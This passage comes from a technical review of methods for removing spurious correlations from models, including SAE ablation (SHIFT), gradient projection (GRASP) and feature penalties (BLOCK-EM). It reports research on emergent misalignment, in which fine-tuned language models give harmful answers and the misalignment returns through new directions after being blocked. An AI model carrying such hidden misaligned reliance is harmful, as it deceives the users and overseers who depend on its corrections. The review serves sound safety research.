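Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) report in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that SAEs at first seemed promising for identifying spurious correlations in datasets, but that simple methods without SAEs gave similar results. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they add that probes built on SAE features did not consistently beat other probes under difficult conditions. These results weaken the case for using SAEs to discover a problem like the reliance on gender in the biographies, but they don't test whether ablating SAE features is a good way to correct it.

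One of SHIFT's developers defends the method on this second ground. In that view, the experiment was mainly meant to show that someone who already knows about a spurious correlation can remove it without any data in which the two features vary separately, not to discover the correlation. The developer accepts that word deletion's success lowers confidence that SHIFT will work on harder problems, but not that it refutes the idea. This seems right, though word deletion doesn't need such data either. SHIFT's advantage is therefore limited to concepts that nobody can delete from the input, which the biographies don't test.

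The same reply argues that an SAE can be useful even if it describes the model only roughly. Other researchers now compare SAEs to clustering, which can suggest hypotheses but often draws boundaries in the wrong places, and they expect a method trained on labels to work better once someone has a hypothesis. For SHIFT, a rough description is enough only if the ablated features contain most of the spurious information and little else. The results on Pythia and CLIP show how much the features' contents vary in this respect between SAEs and concepts.

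A sceptic asked in response whether developers would ever lack the data if they put as much effort into creating it as into training and inspecting SAEs. They wouldn't lack it for professors and nurses, because they could look for male nurses. They might lack it for a reward model that could be rewarding either true answers or answers that people believe, because people can't label the hardest cases if they can't judge them. Developers could still use questions with known answers and hope that the correction carries over to harder ones. Ablation would have to work better than that to justify the effort spent on the SAEs.

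## Does the reliance return when training continues with a feature blocked?

Retraining after SHIFT did not change the language model itself, so the model could not learn new gender features to replace the ablated ones. Fine-tuning, which continues a language model's training on a narrower dataset, usually changes weights throughout the network. If the blocked evidence still predicts the right output, the model may learn another way to use it.

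Much of the research on this problem concerns emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues described in 2025. They fine-tuned language models to write code with hidden security flaws, and the models also began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course. We can therefore treat writing flawed code as the task and the malicious author suggested by the examples as a spurious feature.

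### Removing a concept or removing a correlation

Developers can block a feature like this at three points:

- **After training**, they can ablate it whenever the finished model runs.
- **During fine-tuning**, they can ablate it from the activations at every training step, so that the model has to learn the task without it.
- **In the weight updates**, they can leave the activations alone and remove only the part of each update that would make the model use the feature more.

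The first two remove the concept, including any legitimate use the model made of it before fine-tuning. For instance, a model that reviews code for security flaws needs some idea of what an attacker would do. Blocking the updates removes only the correlation that the fine-tuning data introduced, so what the model had already learned about attackers stays in its weights.

Removing a concept can lower a model's accuracy. In an experiment in *UNMASK* (2026), a correction aimed at eight suspected spurious features erased everything in a BERT model's sentiment subspace, the set of directions that represent sentiment. Accuracy on film reviews fell from 92.1% to 72.2%, though this was a single run.

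### Blocking a direction in the weights

In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) propose GRASP, a method that blocks weight updates and needs no labels for the spurious feature. They use it with LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that keeps each original weight matrix and learns a change Δ*W* to add to it.

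For a training example *i*, the gradient of the loss with respect to a weight matrix is a matrix *g*ᵢ of the same shape. They assume that it has two parts:

*g*ᵢ = *s*ᵢ + *t*ᵢ

The spurious part *s*ᵢ pushes the model towards the spurious feature, and the task part *t*ᵢ contains everything else. The method depends on three further assumptions:

1. **The spurious part is coherent.** On every example it equals αᵢ**uv**′, where αᵢ is a positive number and the prime turns a column of numbers into a row. The direction **v** is a pattern in the matrix's input and **u** is the pattern it adds to the output in response. Only the strength αᵢ varies between examples.
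2. **The task is complex.** Its average gradient μ is spread about evenly over *r* patterns. Flawed code, for example, includes database attacks, memory errors and passwords written into the program.
3. **The correlation is surprising.** The original model does not expect a malicious author behind ordinary code, so learning the association produces large gradients. The average strength ᾱ has to be much larger than both the size of μ and the noise left after averaging over the dataset.

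Under these assumptions, the spurious parts reinforce one another when training adds up the gradients, while the task parts are spread over many patterns. The largest single pattern in Δ*W* should then be the spurious one. GRASP first fine-tunes the model as usual and finds this pattern by singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of patterns ordered by size. If **u**₁ and **v**₁ are the top pair, the paper proves that

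|**u**₁ · **u**| · |**v**₁ · **v**| ≥ 1 − 2‖μ‖ / (ᾱ√*r*) − noise

A value of 1 on the left would be a perfect match. If ᾱ is five times ‖μ‖ and *r* is 16, the middle term is 0.1, so with enough data the product is at least 0.9. More examples shrink the noise in proportion to 1/√*N* but do not reduce the middle term.

GRASP then discards the first fine-tune, keeps only the top pair for each matrix, and trains again from the original model. At each step it replaces the gradient *g* with

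*g* − (**u**′*g***v**)**uv**′

Suppose that the first fine-tune produced the weight change [3 −0.8; 4 0.6], where the semicolon separates the rows. Its two patterns have sizes 5 and 1, and the larger has **u** = (0.6, 0.8) and **v** = (1, 0). If a gradient in the second run is [2 1; 1 3], then **u**′*g***v** is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, and the projected gradient is

[2 1; 1 3] − 2 × [0.6 0; 0.8 0] = [0.8 1; −0.6 3]

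The result has no component along the blocked pattern, since 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. The original weights may already contain some of that pattern, and the projection does not change that amount.

The example also shows how the reliance could return. The blocked pattern writes **u** to the output in response to the first input, but the gradient still writes **u** in response to the second, with a strength of 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3, the same as before the projection. If the second input also carries information about the spurious feature, training can build the same output from it.

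AdamW, the optimiser used in the paper, rescales gradients before applying them, so removing the blocked pattern from the gradient does not guarantee that the weight update excludes it. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues checked this on the 196 matrices of a small model. On average, the component along the blocked pattern fell from 0.718 to 0.015 of the total weight change. The block therefore held, but this check cannot detect reliance that returns through another pattern.

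### Who decides that the direction is spurious?

Singular value decomposition always returns a largest pattern, whether or not it is spurious. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues rely on a person who knows the domain to inspect the pattern and judge whether it is spurious. They do not test how well people do this, and it could be hard work because their largest model has 448 such matrices, each with its own top pair. In the experiments, they already knew which behaviour they wanted to prevent.

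Comparing the patterns' sizes partly checks the assumption that one dominates. The largest was on average 2.3 times as large as the second in a model fine-tuned on medical advice and 2.8 times as large in one fine-tuned on financial posts, while each later pattern was only 1.1 to 1.4 times as large as the next. This supports the assumption, but a simple task would also produce one dominant pattern. In the biographies of professors and nurses, for instance, evidence about profession and evidence about gender both contribute to a single decision. The largest pattern might mix them, in which case blocking it would remove some of each.

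The third assumption fails when the model already predicts the association. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest that this is why the educational version of the insecure code does little harm, and they consider it a strength that their theorem does not apply in such cases. But the algorithm would still return a pattern to block, and if that pattern were part of the task, blocking it would interfere with learning. GRASP may also miss familiar stereotypes. A language model trained on the web probably associates nurses with women already, so biographies that repeat the association would be fairly predictable to it.

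### Three fine-tuning experiments

In the first experiment, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder, a coding model with 32 billion parameters, on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then asked it eight general questions 100 times each. The last column of the table shows the percentage of 1,000 new coding prompts on which the model wrote flawed code. The original model scored 39.9%.

| Method | Misaligned, incoherent answers removed (%) | Misaligned, all answers (%) | Task (%) |
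|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, 2 epochs | 4.0 | 59.1 | 93.9 |
| Ablation during fine-tuning, PCA directions | 0.5 | – | 84.8 |
| Ablation during fine-tuning, SAE features | 2.4 | – | 87.3 |
| Labelled direction blocked, 1 epoch | 0.6 | 1.0 | 78.8 |
| Labelled direction blocked, 2 epochs | 3.3 | 9.8 | 93.6 |
| GRASP, 2 epochs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 86.2 |
| GRASP, 3 epochs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 92.3 |

GRASP eliminated the measured misalignment and, with a third epoch, came within two points of ordinary fine-tuning on the task. Its advantage over ablation is less certain. The two ablation rows are for CAFT, a method from an earlier paper by Casademunt and colleagues. Neither row has a figure for all answers, which suggests that Gilligan-Lee and colleagues quoted published results instead of rerunning CAFT, although they do not say so. If they quoted them, differences in training could explain some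 of the gap.

For the other two experiments, they did run ablation themselves, using directions they derived from the first fine-tune without labelling the concept. Both experiments trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for one epoch. In one, the training data were 7,049 conversations containing subtly wrong medical advice. The task score, from 0 to 5, measured how well answers to new medical questions matched the instructions used to generate that advice.

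The other training set contained 3,407 Reddit posts about personal finance, of which 70% leaned right politically and the rest were neutral. A judge model rated the fine-tuned model's writing on topics such as immigration and gun control, giving 1 for right-leaning text, 0 for left-leaning text and 0.5 for neutral or mixed text. The task score, again from 0 to 5, measured the substance of the model's financial advice.

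| Method | Medical: misaligned (%) | Medical: task | Finance: political lean | Finance: task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 0.336 | 1.69 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.7 | 2.28 | 0.473 | 0.77 |
| Ablation during fine-tuning | 1.3 | 2.85 | 0.459 | 0.87 |
| Ablation after training | 0.3 | 1.18 | 0.416 | 0.82 |
| GRASP | 0.5 | 2.28 | 0.397 | 0.99 |

On medical advice, ablation after training left the least misalignment but roughly halved the task score. The model also refused to answer 65 of the 800 general questions, compared with 10 for GRASP. Ablation during fine-tuning had the best task score, so the choice between it and GRASP depends on how much misalignment matters relative to the task. The absolute numbers are also small, since a fall from 2.7% to 0.5% is fewer than 20 answers.

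On the financial posts, GRASP removed a little over half of the political drift. It scored higher on the task than ordinary fine-tuning, but every fine-tuned model gave less substantive advice than the original. The training data had made the model worse at the task, so this experiment can't show that GRASP preserves useful learning from fine-tuning.

The first two experiments have a different weakness, which Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Inoculation Adapters*. When the wanted behaviour is a narrow form of misconduct and the unwanted behaviour is its general form, any method that limits generalization appears to succeed, even though developers usually want the task to generalize. A better test would pair two traits that both generalize, such as answering in French and being misaligned, and check whether the model learns only the first.

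### The misalignment that came back

The rows for the labelled direction in the coding experiment give the most direct evidence on whether reliance returns. Those runs use the same gradient projection as GRASP but find the direction differently. A judge model labelled answers from the ordinary fine-tuned model as aligned or misaligned, and the blocked direction was the difference between the average activations for the two sets.

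After one epoch, this reduced misalignment to 1.0% of all answers, so the correction would have looked successful, but after a second epoch misalignment rose to 9.8%. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues conclude that training had encoded the malicious persona in new directions. With incoherent answers removed, misalignment rose from 0.6% to 3.3%, close to the 4.0% for ordinary fine-tuning, so by that measure most of it had returned.

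But the paper does not measure these new directions, and there are other possible explanations. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found that misalignment tends to appear late in fine-tuning. In the runs where it appeared, models had on average learned 93% of the task by the last checkpoint that showed no significant change in alignment. With the labelled direction blocked, the task score was 78.8% after one epoch and 93.6% after two. Perhaps the block had done little and the first measurement came too early to detect misalignment. Results for ordinary fine-tuning after one epoch would help to settle this, but the paper does not report them.

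GRASP stayed at 0.0% after three epochs, with a task score of 92.3%. Timing alone doesn't explain this, so the direction it blocked must have mattered. The labelled direction may have been a poor match for the changes that fine-tuning makes to the weights, which would have left some of the original route unblocked from the start. GRASP takes its direction from those changes, which could explain why it worked better.

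### Blocking features while others take over

In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) give more direct evidence that training can find other directions. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give bad financial advice, which raised misalignment on unrelated questions from 0% to 40%. They then looked for SAE features whose values had changed and tested whether each one could cause the misalignment. They kept a feature only if shifting activations along it made the original model misaligned and shifting them the other way made the fine-tuned model less misaligned. They used language models to judge the answers and chose the 20 best features to block.

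In a second fine-tune, they added a penalty for each feature that the first had strengthened:

penalty = max(0, *z* − *z*₀)²

Here *z* is the feature's current value and *z*₀ is its value in the original model on the same text. If *z*₀ is 1.0, a rise to 1.5 adds a penalty of 0.25, while a fall to 0.8 adds none. For features that the first fine-tune had weakened, the penalty applies to falls instead. The original model's use of these features therefore remains unpenalized, as it does in GRASP.

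After one epoch, misalignment was 21% with a penalty weight of 1,000 and 2.8% with a weight of 100,000, although 12% of answers were incoherent at the higher weight. Penalizing 20 random features did not help. Misalignment returned with longer training. At a weight of 3,000, it was about 32% after two epochs, even though the penalty stayed near zero throughout. This model had hidden reliance, like a model that satisfies an input-gradient penalty but still uses the marked region.

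Ustaomeroglu and Qu ran several tests to find the source of the returning misalignment. The blocked features were in layer 20 of 32, so training might have changed later layers to compensate for the block. But misalignment also returned when the researchers froze all the later layers. When they replaced the fine-tuned model's layer-20 activations with those of the original model for each generated word, misalignment fell to 0%. The information responsible was therefore already present at layer 20, outside the 20 blocked features.

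A new search at that layer compared the original model with one in which misalignment had already returned. It found 20 other features that could steer the model, on average about 60% as strongly as the first set. Blocking 100 features drawn from both searches kept misalignment consistently lower during longer training. Someone who inspected the most influential features only once, before the blocked training began, might have had no reason to choose those found in the second search, so inspection would have to be repeated as training continues.

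### Other ways back

Models can also relearn removed concepts that are unrelated to misalignment. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) reports that removing the neurons most important for a concept badly damaged the performance of models trained to recognise names in text. After two epochs of retraining, DistilBERT's average F1 score was back to within 0.022 of its original value. The concept had moved to remaining neurons in earlier layers.

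*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that, in networks that had learned logical clauses, fine-tuning on unrelated clauses could restore an erased clause. The weights moved almost entirely back along the direction of the erasure. Projecting gradients away from that direction might prevent this, but it would not stop a concept from moving elsewhere, as it did in DistilBERT.

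Blocking weight updates has also failed outright. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on bad advice. Nadaf recorded the original model's activations on the same answers, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful, and derived the directions to block from the differences.

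Ablating these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, while ablating random directions left it at 27.5%. But the model's score on the narrow task also fell, from 0.902 to 0. The task was to give bad advice, and the score came from the same alignment ratings, so part of this fall follows by definition from the drop in misalignment. Waiting until after training to ablate the directions removed about a third of the misalignment.

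Projecting the weight gradients away from the same directions had no effect on misalignment, which was 26.6% with the projection and 26.7% without it. This doesn't contradict the result for GRASP, because Nadaf's directions came from activations and GRASP's come from weight changes. The directions that represent a persona in the activations need not be the directions in which training changes the weights.

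Nadaf also tried a method closer to GRASP, blocking weight updates along directions taken from the weight changes of models that were already misaligned. Misalignment fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%. When a prompt asked the model to portray a harmful but capable author, the restriction also reduced its preference for in-character answers from 9.31 to 3.50 on a log-probability scale, compared with 9.56 under a random restriction. Portraying such a character on request can be a legitimate use of the concept, so blocking weight updates can impair uses it is meant to preserve.

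## Can human judgment of features replace group labels?

SHIFT and GRASP both let a person decide what to block, so neither needs group labels. Marks and colleagues go further and say that SHIFT works even if nobody knows the spurious feature beforehand. Whether judgment really can replace group labels depends on what a developer lacks, which could be any of four things:

- **the identity of the spurious feature**, such as gender
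- **labels** showing which examples have it
- **exceptions**, meaning examples that break the correlation, such as male nurses
- **unbiased data** for choosing settings and deciding when to stop training

A developer can have group labels but no examples that break the correlation, or the reverse. If all the professors in a set of biographies are men and all the nurses are women, gender labels can be filled in from the profession, but they add no information because there are no female professors or male nurses. A hospital might instead have many X-rays that break the usual link between scanner and diagnosis, but no record of which scanner took them.

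### What each method uses

In this table, "no" means that a developer could run the method without the information, even if the researchers had it.

| Method | Feature known beforehand? | Labels or marks | Exceptions? | Unbiased data for tuning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Yes | A group label on every training example | Yes | Usually |
| Gradient penalty | Yes | Masks, on as few as 50 toy images | No | Sometimes |
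| SHIFT | No | None | No | No |
| SCR, in *SAEBench* | Yes | Labels for the spurious feature | Yes | No |
| Ablation in CLIP, by Joseph and colleagues | Yes | A label for the spurious feature on every training image | Yes | Yes |
| Muted SAE features, by Ahsan and colleagues | Yes | 50 to 800 labelled images | Depends on the class | Perhaps not |
| GRASP | No | None | No | No |

GRASP replaces this information with assumptions. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues chose datasets in which those assumptions plausibly held, but a developer who doesn't know the spurious feature could not choose a dataset that way.

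The two image methods show why exceptions matter even when labels are plentiful. Joseph and colleagues select SAE features by how much more active they are when the spurious feature is present. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, and 95% of each appear against their usual background. An SAE feature that is 1 on water backgrounds and 0 on land backgrounds has a difference of 1.0. A feature that is 1 on waterbirds and 0 on landbirds averages 0.95 on water backgrounds and 0.05 on land backgrounds, a difference of 0.90. The comparison hardly distinguishes background features from bird features, so the result depends heavily on the threshold chosen with validation data.

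Ahsan and colleagues avoid this problem by labelling either equal numbers of images from each group or images from only one class. If all 50 labelled images show waterbirds, a feature that responds equally to every waterbird cannot correlate with the background. A few well-chosen labels may therefore be more useful than thousands on biased data.

Finding those 50 images can still take work. About half of benign skin lesions have a coloured patch, so any sample will include both kinds. But only 5% of the waterbirds in the training set appear on land, so finding 25 of them requires looking through about 500 waterbirds. The paper also describes a balanced validation set of 800 labelled images, though the smaller sets may have come from it.

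Automated searches for spurious features can need exceptions too. *UNMASK* tests a suspected cue on training examples that have the cue but not its usual label. If the classifier predicts that label more often on these examples than on examples without the cue, it is probably relying on the cue. For the biographies, this test would need professors described as "she", and the training set has none.

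### Most follow-ups to SHIFT use labels

SAEBench uses a gender classifier to select features. If that classifier were trained only on the biased biographies, it would be no different from the original classifier, because the gender and profession labels are identical in those biographies. It can isolate gender only if its training data include biographies where the two labels differ, and SHIFT was designed to work without such examples.

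A footnote in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* equates this kind of selection with the feature skyline, the comparison in which Marks and colleagues used gender labels instead of human judgment. Gadgil and colleagues select features in the same way, as does *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (November 2026). Muhamed and colleagues also used gender labels. All of these experiments can compare SAEs, but they don't test whether a person could select features without the labels.

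The 2024 benchmark's other option, which uses a language model as the judge, comes closer to replacing group labels because it needs no gender labels. But the judge's instructions list gender among the concepts to score, so the judge doesn't have to identify gender as a possible problem.

Most of the direct evidence that human judgment can replace group labels still comes from the original SHIFT experiment, which used two language models, one pair of professions, and judges who already knew about the bias.

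### How much work does inspection save?

Marks and colleagues inspected 67 features for Pythia and 46 for Gemma. Ross and colleagues needed between 50 and 1,000 masks on their toy images. Group DRO needs a group label on each of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds.

The saving is smaller than it looks from these numbers, because judging a feature takes longer than labelling an example. If each feature took three minutes, 67 would take about 3 hours and 20 minutes. In that time, the same person could label the gender of about 1,200 biographies at ten seconds each. SHIFT also needs SAEs, which take a lot of compute to train, although developers can reuse them for other tasks. For a single known feature with plenty of exceptions, labelling may take less time and compute.

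Inspection saves much more when there are many spurious features. *Salient ImageNet* (2021) covers the five most important internal features for each of 232 image classes. For each feature, five workers on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, decided whether it showed part of the main object, a separate object or the background. A feature counted as spurious if most workers chose one of the last two, which happened for 160 of the 1,160 features.

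*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extended this to all 1,000 classes and found that 630 of 5,000 class-feature pairs were spurious. According to *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022), 137 workers each completed about 140 tasks for the extension, at 10 cents per task. That is about 19,200 judgments for $1,920. At the reported average pay of $8 an hour, each judgment took about 45 seconds. Labelling the images of the relevant class for each of the 630 spurious features would take about 800,000 labels, because ImageNet has roughly 1,300 training images per class.

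### Do people recognise spurious features?

The Mechanical Turk workers had an easier question than the person using SHIFT. They judged where a feature was, not whether it was relevant, and location doesn't always indicate relevance. The study also warns that its approach may miss signals without a location, such as gender or race.

A second group of workers checked whether the heatmap for each feature still highlighted the intended attribute on more images. It did for 96.5% of core features but only 86.8% of spurious ones. This check measures how consistent the heatmaps are, not whether the first workers classified the features correctly. *Diffexplainer* (2024), which introduces an automated search for spurious features, reports relatively low agreement between the search's results and the workers' labels in one comparison. It suggests that the visual explanations may have misled the workers,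 though the automated method could also have been wrong.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether people notice a problem they haven't been told about. They trained some image classifiers to rely on an added signal and others not to. They called a classifier "spurious" if adding the signal to an image changed its answer to the associated class more than 85% of the time, and "normal" if this happened less than 10% of the time.

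The user study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Adebayo and colleagues randomly assigned them to two groups and warned only one of them about possible spurious signals. Participants then rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They saw either the classifier's predictions alone or one of three kinds of explanation:

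- **SmoothGrad**, a heatmap that averages input gradients over noisy copies of an image
- **TCAV**, which measures how much a prediction depends on concepts that the user chooses
- **influence functions**, used here to rank the training images that most affected a prediction

The table gives the median ratings:

| Explanation | Normal, no warning | Normal, warning | Spurious, no warning | Spurious, warning |
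|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the spurious classifier. Without a warning, explanations lowered the spurious classifier's median rating from 4 to 3, so they raised some doubt. But influence functions lowered the normal classifier's rating by as much.

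In separate tests without participants, heatmaps and TCAV could reveal a visible tag or stripe when the researchers knew to look for it, but both struggled with a blurred background. Heatmaps also gave false alarms. On dog pictures with an added tag, Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient heatmaps with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. The similarity was 0.71 for a classifier that relied on the tag and 0.76 for one that did not.

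These results don't apply directly to SHIFT, whose users judge individual features instead of a whole classifier. But SHIFT's own test is closer to the condition with a warning, because the researchers already knew to look for gender.

One of SHIFT's developers defends it as a way to remove known correlations, not to discover them, and attributes only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability research to finding problems that nobody anticipated. Defending SHIFT as a tool for known correlations gives up much of the original claim that people can use it without knowing the spurious feature beforehand.

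### Judging edited images instead of features

People may find it easier to judge an example than a feature. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, present a method based on this idea, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD). It repeats four steps:

1. An image generator edits a training image, changing as little as possible, until the classifier gives a different answer.
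2. A teacher, who can be a person, compares the two images and decides whether the edit changed the evidence that should determine the label.
3. If it did not, the edited image joins the training data with its original label.
4. The classifier trains again on the enlarged dataset.

Suppose a classifier for blond hair relies on gender because its training data contain few blond men. When the generator edits a picture of a blond woman to change the classifier's output to "not blond", it may produce a blond man. The teacher sees that the hair is still blond, so the new picture keeps the label "blond". This adds another exception to the correlation between gender and hair colour in the dataset, and the teacher only has to recognise blond hair, not suspect that gender matters.

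CFKD uses "feedback accuracy" to decide when to stop, because accuracy on biased validation images would be a poor guide. To calculate it, Bender and colleagues generate edits of validation images and measure the share that the teacher accepts as changing the right evidence.

They tested CFKD on five tasks, each with a different spurious feature:

- the brightness of a square, with the brightness of the background
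- smiling, with a copyright tag
- blond hair, with gender
- cancer in tissue samples, with the hospital that supplied the sample
- the growth stage of ovarian follicles, with their size

The table gives the average of the accuracies on the four groups, in per cent.

| Method | Square | Smiling | Blond hair | Cancer | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 51.1 | 51.3 | 72.7 | 55.3 | 65.9 |
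| Group DRO | 61.3 | 56.3 | 73.0 | 72.6 | 79.2 |
| Deep feature reweighting | 52.1 | 53.0 | 77.5 | 71.9 | 73.3 |
| Penalty of Dreyer and colleagues | 78.6 | 68.7 | 74.5 | 81.3 | 79.8 |
| CFKD | 94.5 | 79.6 | 79.1 | 78.7 | 83.9 |

CFKD did best on every task except cancer. Bender and colleagues say that the comparison put it at a disadvantage, because the other methods had perfect group labels. But the teacher in most of their experiments was another network, trained on data without the spurious correlation. A developer who had such data could train the classifier on it directly. The table therefore shows what CFKD can do with a very good teacher, but it doesn't establish that a person's judgment works better than group labels.

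The experiment with a human teacher covered only the square task, with a weaker correlation and one round of training. The person's judgments improved the classifier, though less than the trained network's did. When a teacher accepted and rejected edits at random, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance, so the improvement came from the judgments and not just from having more images.

CFKD still worked on the square and smiling tasks when a perfect correlation left some groups empty, a case group DRO cannot correct. However, CFKD depends heavily on the image generator. With an older generator, accuracy on the square and cancer tasks did not improve. CFKD could also take more human work than SHIFT, since 1,000 training images could require 1,000 judgments in every round.

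### Can language models do the judging?

Some models have too many components for people to inspect. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) splits the attention weights in CLIP's last four layers into directions and describes each one in words. With 16 attention heads per layer and 64 directions per head, there are 4,096 directions, so the method uses a language model to pick out the ones related to backgrounds.

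The main evidence for using language models as judges in SHIFT is a correlation of 0.81 between benchmark scores with and without the language model's filter. This suggests that SAEs would usually rank similarly without the filter. But the squared correlation is 0.66, so about a third of the variation in one score can't be predicted from the other.

The correlation is much weaker evidence about whether the judge can replace a person. Both scores start from the same list of influential features, so they would agree even if the judge approved almost everything on it. A high correlation also doesn't mean that the scores are equal, since it would be 1 even if the filter lowered every score by 0.2. To find out whether the judge chooses the same features as a person, researchers have to compare their choices directly.

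*Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) reports such a comparison for 723 candidate features. A panel of three psychologists judged 138 of them valid, and the language model judged 286 valid. They agreed on 103:

| | Psychologists: valid | Psychologists: not valid |
|---|---|---|
| Language model: valid | 103 | 183 |
| Language model: not valid | 35 | 402 |

The model found 75% of the features that the psychologists accepted, but they accepted only 36% of the features it chose. Cohen's κ works out at about 0.31, lower than the 0.44 for gender in the SHIFT benchmark. The paper concludes that language models are useful assistants but people still need to check the models' choices.

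Agreement was higher in *Less is Enough* (2026), where GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, selected SAE features relevant to a task. Two graduate students checked 100 of the selected features for each task and confirmed 84–86% of them. They did not check the features the model had rejected, so the confirmation rate doesn't show how many relevant features the model missed.

For SHIFT, the two kinds of mistake have different effects, which an overall agreement figure does not show. If the judge wrongly calls a spurious feature relevant, the feature stays and so does some of the unwanted reliance. If the judge wrongly calls a core feature irrelevant, ablation removes useful evidence, though retraining may recover some of the lost accuracy.

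Agreement between people can also be misleading. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), two experts sorted SAE features into categories and agreed on 84.2% of the features (κ = 0.79). But both could see the categories GPT-4o had suggested, so some of their agreement may come from following the same suggestions. Newer models may be better judges, but a proper test would require people to categorize the features before seeing the models' answers.

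### When relevance itself is in dispute

The cases so far have had a right answer for the judge to find. In many real tasks, people disagree about which evidence a model should use, or the answer depends on where they will use the model.

Suppose a disease affects 2% of women and 0.5% of men, and a symptom appears in 80% of people with the disease and 10% of people without it. A woman with the symptom has a 14% chance of having the disease, and a man with the symptom has a 4% chance. A model that ignores sex would give both about 9%, assuming equal numbers of women and men. Sex is useful evidence here if the disease really is more common in women. But if doctors have simply diagnosed it less often in men, using sex would repeat their mistake. Neither the SAE feature for sex nor the passages that activate it would show which explanation is correct.

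If the symptom is more common in women, most passages that activate its SAE feature may be about women, and a person might mistake the feature for one about sex. As with "midwife", ablating the feature would remove core evidence, while keeping it would leave some information about sex in the model.

The follicle task is a real example. A follicle's growth stage depends on the layers of cells around the egg, not on its size, but growing follicles are usually larger. Of the 1,507 images, 1,235 are either small and at the early stage or large and growing, so size alone gives the right answer 82% of the time. Bender and colleagues treat size as spurious because it does not define the stage. But size might improve the guess when an image is blurred and the cell layers are hard to see.

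Group labels don't settle these disputes, because anyone who groups data by sex or follicle size must already have decided that the model should not rely on that feature. As Adebayo and colleagues point out, deciding whether a signal is spurious takes knowledge of the subject.

Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, note that an expert might also keep a "spurious" concept that will work well in practice, or remove a core one to see what the model uses instead. In their method, the expert makes one decision about each concept for the whole task, so they can't mark a concept as relevant to one class and irrelevant to another. Water, for instance, is good evidence that a photograph shows a lake but poor evidence that a bird is a pelican. Salient ImageNet avoids this problem by having people judge each feature separately for each class.

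### Replacing labels or producing them

Human judgment has the best chance of replacing group labels when the data contains no exceptions to the spurious correlation, the model represents the spurious feature separately from the core one, and the person knows enough about the task to recognise the spurious feature. The biographies meet all three conditions.

Human judgment can produce labels when exceptions exist but nobody has labelled them. Enouen and Galhotra use concept bottleneck models, which first score an image on a set of readable concepts and then classify it from those scores. An expert marks the irrelevant concepts once, and the model's scores for those concepts then serve as approximate labels on every training image.

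Their method, CBDebug, uses these labels to give each image a weight. It trains a second classifier to distinguish the real pairs of concept scores and class labels from pairs in which the class labels have been shuffled. If this classifier estimates a probability η that an image's pair is shuffled, the image's weight is

η / (1 − η)

In the earlier dataset, 95% of the birds of each kind appear against their usual background. Waterbirds on water make up 47.5% of the real pairs but would make up 25% after shuffling, so each gets a weight of 25/47.5, or about 0.53. Waterbirds on land make up only 2.5% of the real pairs, so each gets a weight of 10. With these weights, background no longer predicts the kind of bird.

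Very large weights can make training unstable, so CBDebug also edits images from the common groups, for example by adding bamboo to a picture of a waterbird on water. Enouen and Galhotra report that the method improved worst-group accuracy by up to 26% over the original model. They argue that removing the marked concepts without retraining is not enough.

Neither human judgment of features nor group labels will work if people cannot say what the model should rely on. Even when they can, both may fail if the data contain no examples where the spurious evidence and the class disagree, and the model has no separate feature for that evidence. Group labels would then match the class exactly, and a person inspecting the features could not ablate the spurious evidence without also removing core evidence. CFKD might still help if an image generator can produce the missing examples and a person can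 label them. This is much harder for a reward model, because people may not be able to tell which answers are true.

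## Which tests can tell removed reliance from hidden reliance?

If a correction has removed a model's reliance on a spurious feature, changing only that feature should leave the output the same. Such edits are the most direct test, but they can be hard to make, so researchers often instead measure something that usually accompanies reliance. From weakest to strongest, the sources of evidence are the explanation used in training, an attribution that training didn't use, accuracy by group on balanced data, and edits. This ranking excludes probes because they test whether a model's activations contain information about the spurious feature, not whether the model uses it.

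### Explanations

An explanation can change without any change in the model's behaviour, so a good score on the explanation used in training shows only that training met its objective. In one case, guided attention moved onto the rationales while the evidence behind the predictions stayed almost the same. A bad score is more useful, because the model is still sensitive to the marked region if the input gradients there are still large on new examples.

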